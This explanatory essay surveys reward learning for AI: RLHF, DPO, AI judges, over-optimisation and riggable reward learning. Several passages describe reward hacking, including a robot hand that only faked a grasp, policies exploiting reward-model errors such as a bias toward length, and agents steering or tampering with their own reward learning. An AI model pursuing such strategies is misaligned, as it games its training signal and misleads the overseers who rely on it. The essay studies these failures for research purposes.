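IRL assumes that demonstrators act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a poor way to teach. They also argue that a robot shouldn't adopt a person's reward function as its own, since a robot that learns someone wants coffee shouldn't want coffee itself. In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this for ordinary expert behaviour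 would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 in the demonstration therefore gains her about 4 afterwards. In a simulated navigation task, demonstrations chosen to be informative also taught the robot more than expert ones did, although an algorithm played the human.

### Learning from comparisons

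A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

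$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap between scores into a probability. The maximum-entropy formula gives the same probability for a driver with exactly two routes. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

A reward model should give high probability to the choices that people made. The standard way to achieve this is to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons. For an answer $y_c$ that people chose over $y_r$, in response to prompt $x$, the loss is

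$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\right)$$

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if people agree | Loss if people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident correct one lowers it. If 73 out of 100 programmers prefer patch C to patch A, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of almost exactly 1, so the size of the gap reflects how divided people are. If patch C beats patch A 73% of the time, and patch A beats an unchanged library 73% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2 and the model predicts that patch C will beat the unchanged library 88% of the time. People's actual choices may not match this prediction.

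According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build a reward function by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Developers typically train on the comparisons only once, because a second pass tends to make the model memorise them. The loss treats each comparison as independent of the others, although Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

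### From backflips to RLHF

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for neural networks. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to make. For each comparison, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Meanwhile, an RL algorithm trained the robot on the reward model's current predictions. The system trained several reward models and asked about pairs of clips on which they disagreed, though on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

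To measure how well the method worked, the team also used tasks with a known score and hid that score from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. On seven Atari games, the results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of RL algorithm. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

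"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The early clips came from a clumsy agent, so the reward model had learned nothing about the situations that a better agent would reach. People therefore have to keep giving feedback during training.

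RLHF applies the same loop to language models, usually after some supervised fine-tuning:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people choose between them.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the choices.
3. An RL algorithm trains the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
4. People compare answers from the new model, and the loop repeats.

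For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlapped heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were unrelated. OpenAI fixed this by averaging all the pairs from a prompt into one update. Lambert's lecture on post-training shows that by 2026 developers were running many rounds, with a reward model or an AI judge scoring new answers in each one.

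The penalty in the third step uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers that $\pi$ gives, of $\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$. The training objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, which limits over-optimisation, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

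This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose that before RL, the agent fixes the date bug with the careless patch A 90% of the time and the correct patch C 10% of the time, and the reward model scores patch C 2 points higher than patch A.

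| $\beta$ | Share of attempts using patch C after training |
|---|---|
| No RL | 10% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |

If the penalty is strong, the agent still writes the wrong patch most of the time, even though the reward model scores the right one higher. A weak penalty lets the agent follow the reward model's scores almost exactly, including where they are wrong. The designer has to choose $\beta$, usually by experiment.

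### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Researchers knew the exact solution before 2023 but couldn't use it directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means adding up over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

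$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat a standard RLHF set-up at summarising posts, holding single-turn conversations and controlling the sentiment of text.

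DPO still defines a reward, and anyone with the models from before and after training can calculate it. In the row of the table where $\beta=1$, training took patch C from 10% to 45.1% and patch A from 90% to 54.9%. The logarithm of 45.1/10 is 1.51 and the logarithm of 54.9/90 is −0.49, a gap of 2, which is the same gap the reward model gave. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written in this form, apart from a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally. DPO therefore removes the RL loop, but people's comparisons still determine which behaviour becomes more likely.

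DPO has the same weakness that appeared in Pong. It normally trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that these don't adapt as the model's behaviour changes. A developer can collect new comparisons and run DPO again, but this brings back the repeated rounds of RLHF.

### Written principles and AI judges

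Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have people write instructions for an AI model to apply. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, while an AI judge, also known as a generative reward model, can work through an answer before scoring it. An influential 2023 prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, told the judge to compare two answers, briefly explain its reasoning and only then pick a winner or declare a tie. It also told the judge to ignore the answers' order and length. Such warnings don't always work, and Pan and colleagues list a preference for certain positions and for the judge's own writing among the known biases. For the date library, a judge that tests a few years before giving its verdict is more likely to notice that patch A accepts 29 February 1900.

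According to Lambert's book, AI judges tended to do worse than ordinary reward models on standard tests in research from 2024 and 2025. Developers have still adopted them widely. In his November 2026 lecture, Lambert said that modern RL environments rely heavily on language models as graders wherever no automatic check exists.

A developer can train on a rubric, such as the checklist used to score patches A, B and C, by using each attempt's score as the reward in the RL update. The developer can then see which items an attempt failed, which a reward model's single score doesn't show. But choosing the items and weights takes much of the same work as writing a reward by hand.

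A constitution or model specification is a written set of principles for how a model should behave in general. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022, an AI model read pairs of answers and picked the one that better followed a written principle. Those choices trained a reward model for harmlessness. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, a judge model used the relevant safety policy to score answers during RL. People still supply the standard in both methods, but they no longer judge individual answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe this human input as weak supervision in the form of a text rubric.

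### Scoring each step

A single score for a whole attempt gives the learner little information about which part went wrong. Lambert distinguishes two kinds of learned reward that deal with this differently. An outcome reward model learns from attempts labelled correct or incorrect and predicts, at every word or piece of a word, whether the final answer will be right. Every part of an attempt gets the same label, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is labelled correct. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, usually correct, neutral or incorrect, and scores each step at its end.

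Suppose the coding agent opens an irrelevant file, finds the faulty line, and then writes that every fourth year is a leap year. A person labelling the steps might mark them as neutral, correct and incorrect. An outcome model would learn to label all three incorrect if the patch failed. Step labels take more effort to collect, because someone who understands the work has to read all of it.

Researchers have also estimated step scores automatically, by continuing an attempt many times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. This count is closer to a value function, which predicts future success, than to a judgement of whether the step is correct. The two differ when the agent usually corrects a wrong step later, or usually fails after a correct one.

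### How often do judges agree with people?

Percentages of agreement can mislead. If experts pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

*LexRubric* (2026) compared the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts on legal questions. On average, the model agreed with an expert on 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59; about 50% agreement would be expected by chance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports higher agreement with the combined labels of five experts, which the judges matched 89% of the time for memorisation and 92% for validity. On a five-level score for structure, the judges matched the experts' labels exactly on only 66.7% of examples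 but were within one level on 98.5%. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the judges disagreed with them.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which had judges and people label undesirable behaviour in AI responses, found a similar pattern with six annotators. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. So on tasks with detailed instructions, a good judge is often about as reliable as another human grader. These samples are all small, and the *EUDAIMONIA* comparison used only 90 responses.

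Judges behave differently when their instructions don't fully determine the grade. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Examiners and models agreed closely where the marking rules covered everything. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the grader, the examiners split two to one between reasonable readings, and the models' grades overwhelmingly followed the majority reading. Training a policy on such grades would reward the majority reading and give the policy no sign that experts disagree.

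Pooling the scores of several AI judges can increase agreement with human experts. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, takes the median of three models' scores. It cites earlier research in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 on a kappa scale over the best single model. However, judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), this happened with five AI judges after Claude Opus 5.5 clarified their rubrics without seeing any human labels.

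A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) made the test harder, with new prompts written by people and more than two answers to choose from. But Shum and colleagues' two reward models were almost equally good at picking the best patch and still performed very differently as rewards, which suggests that harder questions alone won't make accuracy a reliable predictor. To find out whether a reward model works, a developer has to train a policy on it and then judge the policy by some other means.

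## Does learning the reward solve the specification problem or move it?

Learning the reward mostly moves the specification problem. A designer who learns a reward from comparisons doesn't have to define a good backflip or a good patch, which avoids a lot of work on many tasks. The designer still has to decide whose judgement to trust, how that judgement relates to what people want, and how hard to optimise the learned reward. Researchers have found problems with all three decisions.

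### Christiano's three routes

Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, posed the problem in a general form. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluation process gives the attempt a reward between 0 and 1. The process has unlimited access to an expert who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. The problem is to set the reward so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano considered three ways to do this.

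Under direct supervision, the expert grades the agent's attempt. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only had to look at one picture, but the expert would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. So the expert can be much smarter than the agent and still give the copy full marks. Christiano concluded that direct supervision works only if the expert knows more than the agent about whether the agent's action is good. That condition can fail because how the agent produced the action is evidence of whether it is good, and the expert may not have that evidence.

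Imitation rewards the agent for behaving as the expert would. In Christiano's example, an expert stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time. The agent is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. It should stack slowly, but the expert never does. Since the expert's tower falls 1% of the time, an imitator resembles the expert more closely by stacking quickly and failing than by stacking slowly and succeeding. Imitation doesn't solve the problem of the copied picture either. One common method trains a second model to distinguish the agent's work from the expert's and rewards the agent when that model mistakes its work for the expert's, but the second model also has trouble detecting a copy.

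Inverse RL infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. If the expert always builds a perfect tower, that behaviour doesn't show whether height or stability matters more when the agent can't manage both. Christiano thought a second difficulty was more serious. The learned reward function scores the agent's attempts, which the expert would do under direct supervision. If the function doesn't detect that a picture was copied, the agent gets a high reward for copying.

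This failure has occurred in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand trained with human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The people giving feedback knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't tell from what they saw that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

The argument also applies to reward models trained on comparisons, but it is easy to overstate. The judge needs better information about the particular attempt, but it doesn't need greater ability. For example, a proof checker can tell whether a proof is valid even though it can't find one. Labels can also contain information that nobody could get by reading the attempt. Shum and colleagues took their labels from test results, and someone could label a picture as a copy months later, when the original turns up. The trained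 model still has to recognise the flaw from the attempt alone, though, which it can't do if the copy is good enough.

One remedy Christiano proposed is to show the expert how the agent arrived at its action. This is easy if the agent looked up the painting it copied, because a log will show that. If it memorised the painting during training, the evidence is somewhere in its parameters. The agent could learn to explain its actions, but a helpful explanation will sometimes lower its grade, and Christiano thought training it both to earn high grades and to give helpful explanations would need a new approach.

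### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Inverse RL has to choose among many reward functions that fit the same demonstrations, including the all-zero one. The choice becomes much harder if nobody knows how good the expert is at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

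For a driver who takes the motorway home every day, possible explanations include these:

- The driver wants to get home quickly and plans well.
- The driver wants nothing at all and takes the motorway regardless.
- The driver wants the journey to last as long as possible and always picks the worst route for that purpose.

All three fit every trip perfectly. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner, so watching the driver in more cities may not show which reward function is right.

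Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A realistic account of a person is long because it has to describe hundreds of biases. An account in which the person wants nothing and behaves as observed is shorter. An account in which the person wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it is about as long as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs. Part of this argument is informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

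The mistake could be serious. If an agent knows nothing about the planner, anything it does will fall short under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The Bradley–Terry model uses one of them, that people err more often when two options are close in value.

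*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that demonstrations do not fully determine a person's reward function, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person's errors. Only two kinds of change to the reward function would go undetected. One is adding a potential-based bonus, which does not change the best policy. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

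Comparisons reveal more. If people compare pieces of behaviour of every length and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment. The errors help show how much better one option is than another. If every programmer prefers patch C to patch A, the comparisons show only that C is better, but a split vote also shows by how much.

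In an unchanging environment, the remaining uncertainty about the reward is mostly harmless, because all the candidate reward functions lead to the same best policy. It can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose a coding agent can release a change to a website. During training, half of these releases go smoothly, for a true reward of 1, and half cause an outage, for a reward of −1, so the average is 0. A learned reward with the two numbers swapped also averages 0, so it fits the demonstrations just as well. If better tooling then makes 90% of releases go smoothly, the true average rises to 0.8, while the learned one falls to −0.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if reward depends on the outcome as well as the action, the learned reward for an action could take any value wherever the action's results have changed.

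Comparisons avoid this mistake, since people can prefer a smooth release to an outage. But they don't determine the reward for outcomes that could never occur in training. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing people in several environments also narrows the set of possible reward functions.

### Over-optimisation

Real data are limited, so a reward model has errors even in familiar situations. RL then searches for high-scoring answers, and some score highly because of the errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

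Measuring the effect with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised answers against a small model and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

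In the simplest version, called best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. The true quality followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the policy would normally write. The coefficient $\alpha$ gives the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ gives the rate at which errors catch up. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, values chosen for illustration, the curve gives these results:

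| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 147 answers and then falls, although the small reward model's score keeps rising. At $d=4$, the chosen answer is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then still fit the results of an experiment with 60,000.

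The curve for RL was $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. RL moves the policy much further than best-of-$n$ does for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

The decline must come from systematic errors in the reward model, because random errors would only slow improvement. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Choosing higher-scoring answers then raises true quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score, and never lowers it. Systematic errors can lower it. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data. Pan and colleagues add that even a small rewording gives the reward model a text that wasn't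 in its training data, which helps explain why superficial edits can change its score a lot.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise noticeably sooner, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The KL penalty, the usual defence, worked no better than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

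The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. The gap between people's labels and what people want, which caused the robot hand's failure, is a separate, additional error.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in RL also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

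The original experiments used GPT-3 models and did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated them with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable quality grew slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by about 40%. Doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

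For the smallest reward models, the data can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits far worse in every test. Aouad and colleagues also proved a matching limit in a simplified model, where the improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits the improvement when the policy stays close to its starting point, and the second limits it when comparisons are scarce. A developer should therefore increase $K$ only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

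The new experiments still use no human judges, and they reweight or select from existing answers instead of training a policy. The proof also assumes the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons on the policy's latest and highest-scoring answers.

### Agents that influence what they learn

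Collecting feedback during training creates a different problem, because the agent's behaviour can affect the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother. Because the child already knew her answer, the child has learned nothing by asking and has in effect chosen the reward function.

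Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it learns. They call a process uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. They compared an ordinary learner with an uninfluenceable one on a small grid where money lies to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

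| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Uninfluenceable learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the agent knows this | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor, and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

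The second row is the most worrying. An agent that hasn't asked gives the two careers equal probability, so it values the money at 5. Asking would reduce that value to 0, so the agent avoids asking even though it knows what the answer would be.

A riggable agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowered the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child in the first example would still ask her, because a reward of 9 as a banker is more than a reward of 1 as a doctor.

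Preventing the agent from shifting the average isn't enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being chosen, but the agent will make the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

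The uninfluenceable learner relies on a counterfactual. Its instruction is equivalent to "maximise the reward that people would have written in this envelope if they had never turned you on", so it gains nothing by putting its own note in the envelope. But the designer has to define the counterfactual in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so being able to correct a reward function later conflicts with protecting it from the agent.

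This incentive is weak in ordinary RLHF because the reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and the training objective does not reward the policy for influencing the next round. The problem would be more serious for an agent that receives feedback during a long task, or one that already has goals about how later training will change it.

### Checks compared with reward models

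A check such as a test suite has no training data, and its scores don't drift as the policy changes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen such models become subject to reward hacking in large-scale RL. Retraining the models would also have taken more computing power and complicated training.

Their first model, R1-Zero, was rewarded equally for a correct result and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, the team added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly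 reduced coding performance.

Guo and colleagues used reward models for general helpfulness and safety. Their evidence of reward hacking is a training run in which the helpfulness score rose while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a helpfulness model isn't meant to measure contest programming. Still, to limit the risk, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

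That final stage is a hybrid in which checks scored mathematics, code and logic, and reward models scored everything else. During the stage, R1's score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its AIME accuracy went from 78.1% to 79.8%. So the reward models seem to have improved chat without damaging mathematics. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, though, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons that an AI judge made using ArenaHard's prompt format. The tests-first design in Masud and colleagues' survey is a stricter hybrid.

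Later work on software found faults in checks too. Raghavendra and colleagues' checklist caught real problems in patches that had passed the tests. A correct fix can also fail the tests, as patch B did.

| Task | How a check fails | How a reward model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | It rewards a right answer reached by bad reasoning | Long training finds wrong answers that it scores highly |
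| Fixing bugs | The tests leave out a case, such as the year 1900 | The people who compared patches overlooked the same case |
| Writing | No rule captures quality | The policy learns whatever the model overrates, such as length |

A fault in a check is often easier to repair than a fault in a reward model. Once someone adds a test for 1900, patch A can never pass again. Adding comparisons about 1900 to a reward model's training data will probably lower patch A's score, but isn't guaranteed to. For writing, there is rarely a choice between the two. Guo and colleagues had no reliable reward for such tasks, so they relied on human-annotated supervised data and limited RL to a few hundred steps. They describe scaling up RL on these tasks as an open problem.

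### Refreshing, combining and doubting a learned reward

Defenders of learned rewards reply that a reward model doesn't have to stay as it is. In Pong, new comparisons corrected what the early ones had missed. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate how much refreshing should help. If the developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the total quality is

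$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\left(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\right)$$

Refreshing therefore adds $\beta d\log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that every round starts afresh with the same coefficients, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. The estimate also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so refreshing doesn't recover the improvement lost to random noise.

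Another reply is to make the agent uncertain about its reward. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, does this for hand-written rewards. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's main example, the designer writes a reward for a robot crossing grass and dirt, without thinking about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across lava on a new map. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the uncertain robot can't tell which it is. It plans for the bad case and goes around. In simulation, it entered lava less often than the literal robot, but it would also avoid harmless things it hasn't seen before.

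Developers can apply the same caution to learned rewards by training an ensemble of several reward models and giving an answer a low score if the models disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and an odd one 6.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The odd answer has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0, but it loses by 0.4 to 1.9 if the developer uses each answer's lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this approach in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. It nearly eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-$n$ sampling, and also for RL when they added a small KL penalty.

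Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when each member was pretrained separately, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made the same mistakes. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces uncertainty about the reward if each reveals something the other leaves out, but most of the sources they studied leave out similar things. If the programmers who compared the date-library patches all forgot about 1900, five reward models trained on their choices would probably all give patch A a high score.

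## Is specifying reward what holds back capable agents?

Specifying reward holds agents back on some tasks. The claim that it is the main obstacle can mean that designing rewards takes most of the work of building an agent, or that developers run short of tasks with reliable graders. It can also mean what Daniel Dewey called the reward engineering principle, that specifying reward gets harder as agents become more general and act with less supervision. The evidence is strongest for the shortage of graded tasks.

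### How much of the work is reward design?

In control problems, the work of specifying a reward grows quickly with the number of requirements. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a task whose reward has three penalties, including one for being in lava and one for running out of energy. The designer has to weight each penalty so that the agent avoids the penalised behaviour without giving up on its main task. Trying every combination of ten values per weight takes 1,000 training runs, and with six penalties it would take a million. The thesis concludes that tuning weights doesn't scale, and proposes that designers set limits on unwanted behaviour instead. For example, a designer might allow the agent to be in lava up to 1% of the time and leave the training procedure to find the weight that achieves this.

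Nobody seems to have measured what share of a project such tuning takes up. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers have put a great deal of effort into learning algorithms and almost none into reward functions.

Companies that train language models spend much of their effort deciding how the model should behave. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, discussed this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language report, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Schulman said that post-training teams are large because humans have to judge the model's behaviour in countless situations. He expects that deciding what we want will be the last job left to humans, even if AI does all the technical work. He calls this the first part of alignment, separate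 from achieving a goal that has already been set.

Schulman was predicting which work people will keep. His prediction could come true even if deciding what we want took very little time, so it doesn't show that reward design is what slows training today. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten, distinguished research with a clear target, which AI can optimise, from research in which nobody can state the target in advance. His example of the second kind was Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict text while DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. O'Neill credits that decision to human intuition.

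### The market for graded tasks

An RL environment combines a task, a setting and a grader. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments to AI developers. Some copy websites such as DoorDash for agents to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds, which would total roughly $4 million to $20 million. Much more money goes to firms that hire people, such as Surge, whose annual revenue Kourabi and Patel estimate at close to $1 billion. These firms supply experts, including doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, who design tasks, write model answers and specify what earns reward.

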